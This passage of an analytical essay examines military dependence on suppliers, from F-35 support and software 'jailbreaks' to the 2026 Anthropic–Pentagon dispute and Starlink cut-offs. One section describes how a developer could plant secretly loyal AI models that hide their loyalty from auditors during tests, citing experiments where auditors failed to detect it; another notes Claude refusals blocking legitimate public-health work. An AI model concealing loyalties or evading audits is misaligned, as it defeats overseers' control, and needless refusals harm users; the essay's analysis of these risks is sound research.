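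Britain could therefore do real damage by stopping deliveries, but mostly to jets that Lockheed Martin has yet to build, while an American cut-off would hit jets that Britain needs to fly now. Britain would also hurt its own industry. The defence company BAE Systems earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26% at home. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, cites those figures to show that dependence is mutual, but they also mean that BAE would lose its largest market if the British government ordered it to stop serving the United States.

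Turkey is the only client that has tested this argument. Turkish companies had been major subcontractors for years when Washington expelled the country from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. The United States and its partners moved the Turkish work elsewhere and blocked Turkey from receiving jets and parts it had already paid for. A share in production makes expelling a client more expensive, but it did not prevent Turkey's expulsion.

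### What other clients do after a cut-off

A supplier that cuts off one client may lose other clients' future business, so it has to weigh that loss against what it gains from pressing the one client. This risk restrains the supplier only if other clients notice, believe the same could happen to them, and can buy elsewhere.

The F-35 programme would suffer if it lost foreign buyers. It needed foreign sales to bring down a lifetime cost of more than $1.7 trillion, according to Fortune (2025), and 408 jets were on order from Lockheed Martin in January 2025. Jennings (2025), in *Paris Air Show 2025*, reported that about 700 F-35s, including American ones, will be based in Europe by the early 2030s.

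Clients noticed when Washington paused aid to Ukraine in March 2025, even though it had withheld nothing from any F-35 operator. Within two weeks Portugal's defence minister questioned a planned purchase because the Americans might limit "use, maintenance, components". Canada began reviewing its order for 88 jets. In *Trump's handling of Ukraine and tariffs has NATO rethinking the U.S.-made F-35* (Neuman, 2025), aerospace consultant Richard Aboulafia said that even if the kill switch was a myth, the rumours probably showed a lack of trust.

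Opinions about the F-35 changed more than orders did. Belgium confirmed in July 2025 that it would buy 11 F-35s in addition to the 34 it had ordered in 2018 (Brussels Signal, 2025, *French fighter jet maker slams Belgium’s decision to buy American planes*). Francken had said that Belgium had no capacity to choose anything else. Peter Merz, the head of the Swiss Air Force, argued that European competitors also depend on the United States (Dahm, 2025, *Portugal cancels F-35 purchase*). He has a point, since Sweden's Gripen has an American engine, and the Rafale and the Typhoon contain American electronics. A year later, Canada was still reviewing its plans.

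Turkey's expulsion seems to have hurt the F-35 programme even less. Canada chose the aircraft in 2022, and Greece announced plans to buy it in 2024. Turkey was expelled for buying Russian missiles, which other buyers could tell themselves they would never do. Clients seem to punish a supplier for cutting off another client mainly when they can imagine being next, so the supplier can face little penalty if they accept its reason or dislike the client it cut off.

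### Withheld payments for TR-3

Clients have leverage of their own, and the clearest example is the dispute over the F-35's delayed TR-3 computer upgrade. In July 2023 the Pentagon began a year-long refusal to accept jets with the upgrade because it did not work properly (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). About 100 finished aircraft piled up at Lockheed Martin's facilities. Defense One (2024) reports that the Pentagon withheld $7 million per jet during the halt, or roughly $700 million if that applied to all of them.

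F-35 deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software that was good enough for training. The Pentagon then withheld about $5 million per jet, roughly 6% of the $82.5 million average price Reuters gave for an F-35A, until the aircraft could fight. "We will not pay for that which we have not received," said Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief. Defense One (2025) reported that the programme office reduced the amount withheld to $1.2 million per jet in early 2025 because Lockheed Martin had made progress, and that it expected to release the rest in 2026.

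The Pentagon made delay expensive for its supplier, which the newspaper publisher in Klein and colleagues' example could not easily do to the owner of the press. But in September 2025 programme officials still didn't expect the first combat-capable jets with the upgrade until 2026, three years late. The Pentagon had also agreed the terms with Lockheed Martin, according to FlightGlobal, and it was accepting jets that could not yet fight because it still wanted them.

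The Pentagon's leverage over support has been weaker still. Its inspector general found that by July 2025 the department had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion on a support contract without reducing the price for poor results, although readiness was below the military services' minimums (DoD OIG, 2025). The contract contained no readiness requirements, so the Pentagon had given up the means of enforcing those minimums before the work began.

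Smaller clients have some bargaining power when they order, but less after they sign. Jennings reported in *Belgium opts for European rather than US assembly for future F-35A buy* that Belgium used its follow-on purchase to move assembly of the new jets from the United States to Italy. Several law firms and the US embassy in Bern described Switzerland's contract as fixed-price, but in August 2024 the Joint Program Office indicated that the costs could still rise, according to the Swiss procurement office armasuisse.

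The TR-3 dispute is also a poor guide to a conflict with Washington, because the Pentagon was withholding money from a company. A Belgian government could do the same over late jets, but if the United States stopped sending mission data for political reasons, withholding a few million dollars per aircraft would hardly change that decision.

### Could a client "jailbreak" the jet?

Tuinman suggested another way around dependence on the supplier in February 2026, when a podcast host asked him whether Europe could modify the F-35's software without American approval. According to Daily Sabah's *Possible to 'jailbreak' F-35 like iPhone, Dutch minister claims*, he first avoided the question by saying that it remained to be seen whether the Americans would show their true colours. He then said that one can jailbreak an F-35 "just like an iPhone", meaning that a user could remove the manufacturer's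 restrictions and install other software, but he refused to elaborate. He also claimed, more modestly, that even without updates the F-35 would still be better than other fighters.

Running altered code on an F-35 looks very difficult, though perhaps not impossible for a state with time and physical access to the aircraft. On secure military systems, the computer checks each program for a digital signature made with a secret key, and changing a single instruction makes the signature invalid. A client would have to obtain the key or defeat the check. According to The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026), it would probably also need the tools to build the software and the systems to test it, because without them it might make the jet unstable. The F-35's actual design is classified, so this reasoning relies on normal practice for secure military systems.

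If the Dutch jailbroke their F-35s, the jets would accept Dutch software and perhaps Dutch threat data, but somebody would still have to produce that data. The laboratory in Florida that makes mission data files for Australia, Canada and Britain has a team of 90. New code also would not supply a canopy or repair a sealed component. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, adds that a jailbreak could provoke Washington into stopping parts and support. A jailbreak would therefore make most sense after Washington had already cut these off, when the client had little left to lose and wanted more use out of the jets that still flew.

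Tuinman had sounded less confident a year earlier, when he told parliament that his ministry often lacks the technical knowledge to maintain such software itself. In March 2026 his successor, Derk Boswijk, had to explain the jailbreak remark. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), he said that Tuinman had been discussing a "very unlikely" situation and had not called for breaking the F-35 agreements. Another member asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible and whether the contracts allowed it. Boswijk gave much the same reply and answered neither question, perhaps to protect a secret or to spare Tuinman embarrassment.

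### From fighter jets to AI developers

These arguments apply differently when the supplier is an AI developer that has few rivals and many civilian customers, and earns a small share of its revenue from any one armed force.

The claim that a force weakens only slowly after a supplier cuts it off also holds for AI models if the client has a copy of the weights, but not if the supplier hosts the model. The claim that a supplier can't direct a force is also weaker for AI models, because a developer can build a model to refuse some requests.

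Mutual dependence in production hardly carries over to AI models. British factories make part of every F-35, but an armed force that subscribes to a model usually makes no part of it. A country whose companies supply chips or host data centres has comparable leverage, though its defence ministry would have to persuade or compel those companies to use it.

Reputation still matters, but cutting off an army could either hurt or help an AI developer's reputation with its other customers. F-35 customers are all armed forces, so each can imagine being cut off too. An AI developer's customers include banks, hospitals and schools. Some might fear that a developer willing to cut off an army would one day cut them off, while others might be pleased that it had refused military work. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, including $200 million from one armed force. Losing that client costs it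 1% of its revenue, so even a small reaction among the other customers could matter more. If there are few rivals, unhappy customers may complain but stay, as Belgium did with the F-35.

The client's leverage from withholding payment shrinks most. If the armed force in this example held back 6% of its bill, as the Pentagon did with TR-3, the developer would be short $12 million, or 0.06% of its revenue. The developer's own government can threaten much worse than a foreign armed force that is only a customer can.

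## The case for and against an AI developer keeping some control

In early 2026 the US government carried out a threat of this kind against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to lift two restrictions on the armed forces' use of Claude. The dispute has become the main example for both sides of the debate over whether an AI developer should keep any control over military use of its models.

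### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed more than the civilian one, including offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human taking part, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

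The Pentagon didn't treat these restrictions as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

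### From the January memorandum to the designation

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers to accept such terms and considering a break with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

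Relations had worsened because of a raid in early January, in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Anthropic then asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Fortune, 2026). The court record of what appears to be the same episode mentions only a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive, and doesn't show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

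Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

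Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had offered in return to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. This was unlikely to settle the dispute, because Anthropic objected that those laws permit too much.

Amodei refused on 26 February. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. But a government could consistently think a product is essential and its maker unreliable.

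The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. It was narrower than Hegseth's post, excluding the company only from contracts that involve national security systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on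 9 March (Allyn, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*), and in August the district court ruled the designation unlawful.

### Why a developer's limits might be a safeguard

A developer trains and tests its model, so it may know about weaknesses that the client hasn't discovered. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that they did not second-guess the military's expertise. He considers today's models too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans in a surveillance programme than its user intended.

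Taken alone, this is a better argument for a warning than for a ban. The maker of an engine that fails in extreme cold can warn the buyer and let the buyer decide whether to take the risk. And although the developer knows the model, it may know little about the weapon, the mission or the people supervising them. A ban makes more sense if the client is likely to ignore the warning, for example because it fears that a rival will deploy such weapons first.

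Amodei also argues that the law lags behind what AI makes possible. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The records are scattered, and combining them would take a great many analysts. A capable model could automatically assemble them into a picture of the life of everyone in the population. This would be legal in many cases, although legislators never decided that it should be.

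The restriction on fully autonomous weapons is therefore likely to be needed for less time than the one on mass surveillance. Amodei accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, so his objection to them should weaken as models become more reliable and the military builds better oversight. His objection to mass surveillance grows stronger as models improve, because better models make surveillance more effective, and only a change in the law would make that restriction unnecessary.

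A developer that refuses to supply its model for a certain purpose may also partly restore a check that automation removes. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to journalists. A model does none of this unless somebody has trained it to, so a ruler who can replace people with models faces less resistance.

The effect of a developer's refusal depends on the alternatives. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. When rivals have models of similar quality, one developer's refusal may only delay a use or make it more expensive. It could prevent the use if every capable developer refused, or if the refusing developer was far ahead of the others.

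Refusals can also block work that nobody considers abusive. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign of malice. But the agency might not have had time to wait for a fix during an epidemic, and a military unit might not have time during a battle.

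### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Michael's main objection was that company limits on military use are undemocratic. Congress makes the laws, he argued in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), and no company may "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can cut off funding. The public has no comparable way to punish the people who wrote a company's restriction if it leads to deaths.

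This objection applies even to a wise restriction, because the developer would have chosen it rather than the public. If Anthropic can forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance because its leaders think it wrong, another developer can forbid the use of its AI to defend an ally because its owner does business with the attacker.

The commentator Peter Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, called the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible" but thought its enforcement was terrible. He compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which makes missiles but doesn't choose their targets. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic restricted kinds of use, not particular targets. Wildeford also recalled a case that explains some of the Pentagon's anxiety. When Google pulled out of a project to analyse drone footage, analysts lost tools they had been promised, and programmes that had taken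 months to prepare had to start again.

Commanders also need to know before an operation what will work during it. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. The court read this as an offer of flexibility and found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Anthropic may well have meant it generously, but no commander can rely on a permission that someone outside the chain of command might refuse. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the dispute over autonomous weapons grew out of a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. Defenders may have only minutes to respond to a missile, so a flat ban would be easier to plan around than an exception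 they had to request by telephone.

Vague terms cause a similar problem. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* called Anthropic's prohibitions "extremely vague" and warned that they could give the company authority over the Pentagon. Suppose an officer approves an area and a drone picks its own targets inside it. If Anthropic decides whether this counts as fully autonomous, it has a say in military operations even if it doesn't want one. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. That answer works only where the exceptions have clear boundaries. He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, which is reasonably precise, but it's harder to tell when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance.

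Defenders of Anthropic answer that the government agreed to the restrictions voluntarily. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that a government that doesn't want to be restricted shouldn't sign a contract that restricts it, and can buy from another developer. Everyone in the lawsuit accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, according to the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On this view the restrictions had democratic approval of a sort, because officials who answer to an elected president had agreed to them. This is a good reply as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers, but the government's agreement would mean much less if only one developer had a model good enough for the job.

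Democratic accountability also works badly for secret programmes, since voters can't punish what they don't know about. The Pentagon has promised to obey existing surveillance law, and Michael told DefenseScoop, "We want guardrails." But the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a secret use was lawful, and perhaps no one else would review their decision.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) responds to the dispute by arguing for new laws. If the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, the law should forbid it. Such a law would have the authority that Anthropic's terms lack, and it would also bind Anthropic's rivals. But passing it may take years, and Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes AI governance as gridlocked. The safeguard argument is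 most persuasive in the meantime, and becomes much weaker once a legislature has considered a use and decided to allow it.

### How a developer's leaders could seize power

Some AI safety researchers worry that a developer could use its control over military AI to stage a coup. Both sides of this argument tend to assume instead that the developer is at worst mistaken or self-righteous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, gives the fullest account of the risk. It considers future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. A coup today needs soldiers, who rarely cooperate in established democracies, but AI-controlled weapons could make them unnecessary.

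One route is a secret loyalty, where a model serves a particular person's interests while appearing to serve its users. Once AI systems do most of the developer's work of building new models, the chief executive orders them to make the next model loyal to him, and few human engineers remain who might notice. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Years later the armed forces buy one of its descendants, or weapons that it designed. They test what they buy, but the system hides its loyalty during tests, and the developer may be the only organisation with AI good enough to detect it. The system then behaves normally until it receives an order. It wouldn't need to control the whole army to carry out a coup, since 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

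The other route, exclusive access, doesn't require the armed forces to buy anything. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to compete. One of them automates its research first and pulls ahead. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a rival four months behind would have far weaker models. The leading company keeps its most dangerous models for internal use, and its leaders demand unmonitored access to them. A handful of people could then use much stronger AI than anyone else has to break into military systems, design new weapons or plan a takeover.

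This is a chain of conditions, and Davidson and colleagues don't claim to know how many executives would want to seize power. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Experiments have since made the idea less speculative. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) describes work by Lamerton and Roger, who trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a particular person or organisation under specific conditions. Auditors who could study only the models' answers failed to distinguish these models from normal ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalties, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. These loyalties were narrow, and it is still unknown whether anyone can train a model to judge for itself how best to serve the person or organisation it is secretly loyal to.

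An owner may also influence a model by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which also supplies GenAI.mil, said this was unintended.

The Forethought report describes dangers from heads of state as well as from developers. A head of state could demand military AI that obeys him personally, and a developer could obstruct him by refusing to build it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers' terms of service for government contracts to prohibit helping with coups. An "any lawful use" clause seems compatible with this prohibition, because a coup is illegal. The two conflict when a leader insists that his order is lawful, because Davidson and colleagues would want the model to be able to refuse even then.

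In a reply, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) accepts that company leaders and states are the main threat but is more hopeful about defences. He counts only about 25 high-priority candidates whom a secret loyalty might serve, so auditors can test a model for loyalty to each. Defenders can also rehearse the attack on their own models to learn what traces it leaves. Finally, somebody has to tell the AI researchers what to do, probably in plain language, so a company can watch for those instructions.

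The last of these defences is weakest against the people Banerjee fears most, senior executives, who he notes can bypass their own company's monitoring. His proposal to have models from several companies check one another's work looks stronger, because it puts the check outside the developer and one conspirator is unlikely to have corrupted every company's model. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable model to check its work. A government that bans a leading developer also has one fewer model to compare.

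### Published limits and hidden influence

In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon confused contractual limits that both sides can read with secret influence over the model by its developer. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a reason to fear that it might disable or alter Claude during a war, and he warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". But the restrictions were only promises by the Pentagon. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, couldn't see the Pentagon's requests, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A company planning sabotage would also have had good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and avoid attention.

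The arguments for and against a developer's control apply very differently to the two.

| Argument | Published limit in a contract | Unannounced influence over the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how its model fails | Supports it, because the client learns about the weakness | No support, because the client learns nothing |
| The law lags behind new uses | Supports it until the legislature decides | Little support, because legislators can't review it |
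| A refusal can block abuse | Some support, if the client keeps its word or fears exposure | Some support, but the developer could block legitimate uses as well |
| Elected governments answer for the use of force | A moderate objection while officials can reject the terms | A very strong objection, because no official agreed |
| Commanders can't plan around a private veto | An objection mainly to vague terms and case-by-case permission | A very strong objection |
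| The developer's leaders could seize power | Hardly an objection | A very strong objection |

An AI developer's leaders could have exclusive access to its AI even if it had no military clients. Removing the restrictions from a Pentagon contract would not affect that access, so exclusive access is not an argument for or against the developer keeping some control.

Refusals that a developer trains into its model are harder to classify. They are technical, but the developer can publish them, and clients can then test the model and decide whether to buy it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) similarly suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents openly, but not with secret ones. Unlike Anthropic's contract, a published refusal can also stop a forbidden use when a client breaks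 its promise. That makes it a better safeguard against a dishonest government, but also closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to, and the model would also refuse an honest commander if it misjudged his request.

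## How long a force keeps working after support stops

After past cut-offs of support, the first losses appeared within hours in one war and over years in another. This is some evidence both for people who equate dependence with control, who expect a force to decline quickly, and for people who see only leverage, who expect a slow decline. Other events always coincided with the cut-offs, so it is easier to establish how fast each one took effect than how much damage it did.

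### Russia's loss of Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, connects users through small portable dishes called terminals. SpaceX never officially offered the service in Russia. But according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (2026), reports emerged from 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals obtained through third countries and front men. The troops used them for internet access at the front and to send video from drones.

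In late 2025 the Russians also began mounting terminals on the drones themselves. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of about 30 kilometres. A terminal on board let its operators steer it by live video and hit trucks on a highway up to 100 kilometres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Ukraine also found the satellite link hard to jam.

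In late January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone flew into Kyiv's government district, so low that officials on the seventh floor saw it pass below their windows. Shuster (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then took evidence of Russian Starlink use to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX.

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit that disconnected terminals moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, according to DroneXL (2026). A BM-35 drone reportedly flies at 150 to 200 kilometres per hour, so its operator would lose contact, while a dish beside a trench would keep working. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, called the speed limit a temporary emergency measure in Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. The lasting solution was a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian users registered theirs,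 and SpaceX disconnected the rest on 4 or 5 February (accounts differ). Someone familiar with the work told Shuster that the software for the list took about a day to create.

The speed limit also affected Ukraine. Shuster was about to join a Ukrainian drone unit when its commander warned him that connections were failing above 80 kilometres per hour. That unit and many others grounded their drones for a few days until they could register their terminals. SpaceX could restrict the service almost at once, but restricting it for only one side took longer.

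Russian operators first lost control of long-range drones, and units at the front then lost internet access when the list took effect. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) describes immediate chaos in the radio messages a Ukrainian unit intercepted at the time, including a soldier's complaint that his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left.

The Russians soon recovered part of what they had lost. Wilk and Żochowski (2026) wrote in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* that the Russians relied mainly on traditional communications for several days. By 9 February, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was sending large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. It also made more use of mesh networks for drones, in which each drone passes the signal to the next. A mesh needs many drones in the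 air at once, all with the right modems, so the Institute for the Study of War doubted that it could support precise strikes at the same rate.

How long Russian forces could keep working after losing support therefore depended on the task. They lost the ability to steer cheap strike drones far behind the front almost immediately. They could still pass orders to infantry units from the first day, though by worse means than before, and those means improved somewhat within a week.

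### How much the cut-off changed at the front

Beskrestnov called the Starlink cut-off a "disaster" for Russia and said troop command had collapsed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon* (2026). Kolomychenko expected inefficiency but no collapse, because the Russians still had radios and fibre-optic cables. The available figures are closer to her view. Kyiv Post's *Zelensky Says Southern Gains Not Linked to Russian Starlink Shutdown* cites an estimate that Russian infantry assaults fell by 20–30%. Daily clashes fell from 180–200 to 130–160.

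The US Defense Intelligence Agency and US European Command judged Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded", according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who reports to Congress on American support for Ukraine. In March the Defense Intelligence Agency still rated Russia's command and control as more effective than Ukraine's, so a force can evidently lose its best communications service and remain the stronger side.

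The inspector general also linked the cut-off to Ukraine's recapture of about 400 square kilometres. The timing fits, since Ukraine retook 201 of them in five days in mid-February, its fastest gain since June 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Made Fastest Battlefield Gain in 2.5 years Last Week*. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said the southern operation had begun a month before the Starlink decision and the two were not directly connected. *Slowdown in Russia's advances on the front. Day 1469 of the war* (Nieczypor, Tarociński and Żochowski, 2026) dates the start of the operation to early February instead. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Gwara Media laughed at reports that villages had just been freed, saying his side had already held them for two months.

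Zelensky had also said that his forces were "without a doubt" exploiting Russia's Starlink problems, which is compatible with Ukraine's gains having started before the cut-off. Russia added to its own difficulties on 10 February, when its internet censor slowed Telegram, the messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone sightings. Russian troops were still advancing near Sloviansk, on another part of the front. The cut-off most likely enlarged gains that Ukraine was already making in the south, though nobody can say by how much.

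The loss of long-range drone control lasted much longer than the confusion at the front. In February, the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least six months to recreate some of what Starlink had given it. Nine months after the cut-off, Flynn (2026) reported Kyiv's claim that Russia was using its new Rassvet satellites for military communications (*Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). In December, Defense Express described Rassvet equipment in a Molniya, the same type of drone that had carried Starlink (*Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*). Gutterman wrote that a full replacement could still be years away because of faulty satellites and a lack of terminals (*Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*).

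Russia had no contract with SpaceX, so it got no notice period. A lawful client might get one, but it couldn't use that time to stockpile satellite connections as it could spare parts. Ukraine had official access but experienced a similar shock in October 2026. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment fell 71% on the first day of limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

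### The American pause of March 2025

The United States stopped all aid to Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, after a televised argument between Presidents Trump and Zelensky. The pause covered intelligence as well as weapons, and losing intelligence can affect an army sooner. The army can keep firing the shells it already has, but a report of an enemy column's position may be useless by evening.

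Shuster writes that Ukraine's offensive in the Russian region of Kursk faltered without American intelligence, and its troops soon had to pull back. Zelensky did not blame the Americans. Ukraine had entered Kursk in August 2024 and had been losing ground there for months, so its troops might have retreated anyway. The week-long pause in intelligence may have made them retreat sooner, but one week in a long battle is too little evidence to tell how much sooner.

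The reported effect on Ukraine's F-16 fighters would have been slower. The jets carry a jamming pod, the AN/ALQ-131, which confuses Russian radar by sending out powerful radio signals on the frequencies the radar uses. If the Russians move their radars to slightly different frequencies, the pod still runs but jams the wrong ones until someone reprograms it. An American official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* said the pod can give pilots "a pocket of air superiority" for a moment, which may be all a strike needs.

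A US Air Force squadron had been doing the specialised work of reprogramming the electronic warfare equipment on Ukraine's F-16s to counter Russian threats, according to TWZ. In March 2025 David Axe, an analyst writing in Forbes, reported that Washington had halted support for the jets' electronic warfare pods. *U.S. freezes F-16 technical support for Ukraine* (Boianivska, 2025) summarises his argument that this would expose the jets to serious risks without disabling them, and that French Mirage 2000s could partly offset those risks. Axe warned that the pods' programming "could become obsolete in a short time", as quoted by Zona Militar.

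This analyst is the only source for the report that support had stopped, and his warning was a forecast. The way the pods work makes the forecast plausible, but as with the F-35's threat data, how fast the jammers became less effective would depend on how often the enemy changed its radars. A week was probably long enough to feel the loss of intelligence but too short to show how fast the jammers would have declined.

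### The Afghan Air Force without its contractors

The main support that Afghanistan's air force lost was maintenance by contractors. The United States had supplied it with Black Hawk helicopters and light attack aircraft, and contractors did nearly all the maintenance on the Black Hawks. In its 2020 agreement with the Taliban, the United States promised to withdraw its contractors along with its troops, and most of the contractors left in the spring and summer of 2021. American advisers had warned in January 2021 that, without contractors, none of the aircraft types would stay effective in combat for more than a few months.

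For some aircraft types, even that estimate was optimistic. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) reported in July 2021 that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly had fallen from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. For the AC-208, a small armed aeroplane, it fell from 93% to 63%.

The mechanics' departure was only part of the cause. The Taliban were capturing one district after another, and the Afghan army had lost most of its American air support, so it relied far more on Afghan pilots. According to SIGAR, every type of aircraft was flying at least 25% beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. The fleet was wearing out faster just as the mechanics left, and the two effects can't be separated using the figures.

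Contractors tried to guide Afghan mechanics by video from abroad. This gives mechanics some help if they already know the aircraft, but one who has never rebuilt a gearbox will probably not learn how by video call during an offensive. The government fell on 15 August, so it is unknown how far readiness would have dropped or whether the air force's own mechanics would eventually have coped.

The Afghan case supports the view that dependence amounts to control, even though losing maintenance takes effect slowly. Two months is much longer than a force would have after losing a satellite link, but training enough mechanics takes years. The army's ability to operate without support would therefore run out long before it could replace that support, and the enemy attacked during this gap. But the army also suffered from corruption, unpaid soldiers and the shock of the American withdrawal, so better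 maintenance might well not have saved it.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran is the best example of a client that kept its force working after support stopped. Before the 1979 revolution, it had received 79 F-14 Tomcats, then among the most advanced fighters in the world, along with long-range Phoenix missiles and American technicians. The technicians left during the revolution, and the United States soon cut off parts and missiles. Iraq invaded in September 1980.

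Iran flew its F-14 Tomcats throughout the eight-year war that followed, partly as airborne radar stations to warn other aircraft. Its engineers stripped some jets to keep others flying, made certain parts themselves and bought others through smugglers. Because they could not get more Phoenix missiles, they also tried to adapt the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile that Iran already owned, for use on the F-14. Estimates of how many F-14s could fly at any one time in the 1980s vary widely, and some are below 20.

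The United States never lifted its cut-off of support for Iran's F-14s. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon destroyed many of them to keep their parts from reaching Iran. But some Iranian F-14s were still flying in 2022, when one crashed near Isfahan after a technical fault.

Iran fought a war despite Washington's refusal to supply parts, which is strong evidence that controlling a force's parts does not mean controlling the force. The refusal did limit how many aircraft Iran could use and how well it could arm them. Iran was fighting for its survival and accepted risks that a peacetime air force would not. It had highly trained crews from the Shah's time, and Iraq's air force was a much easier opponent than America's would have been.

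### Why some systems last longer than others

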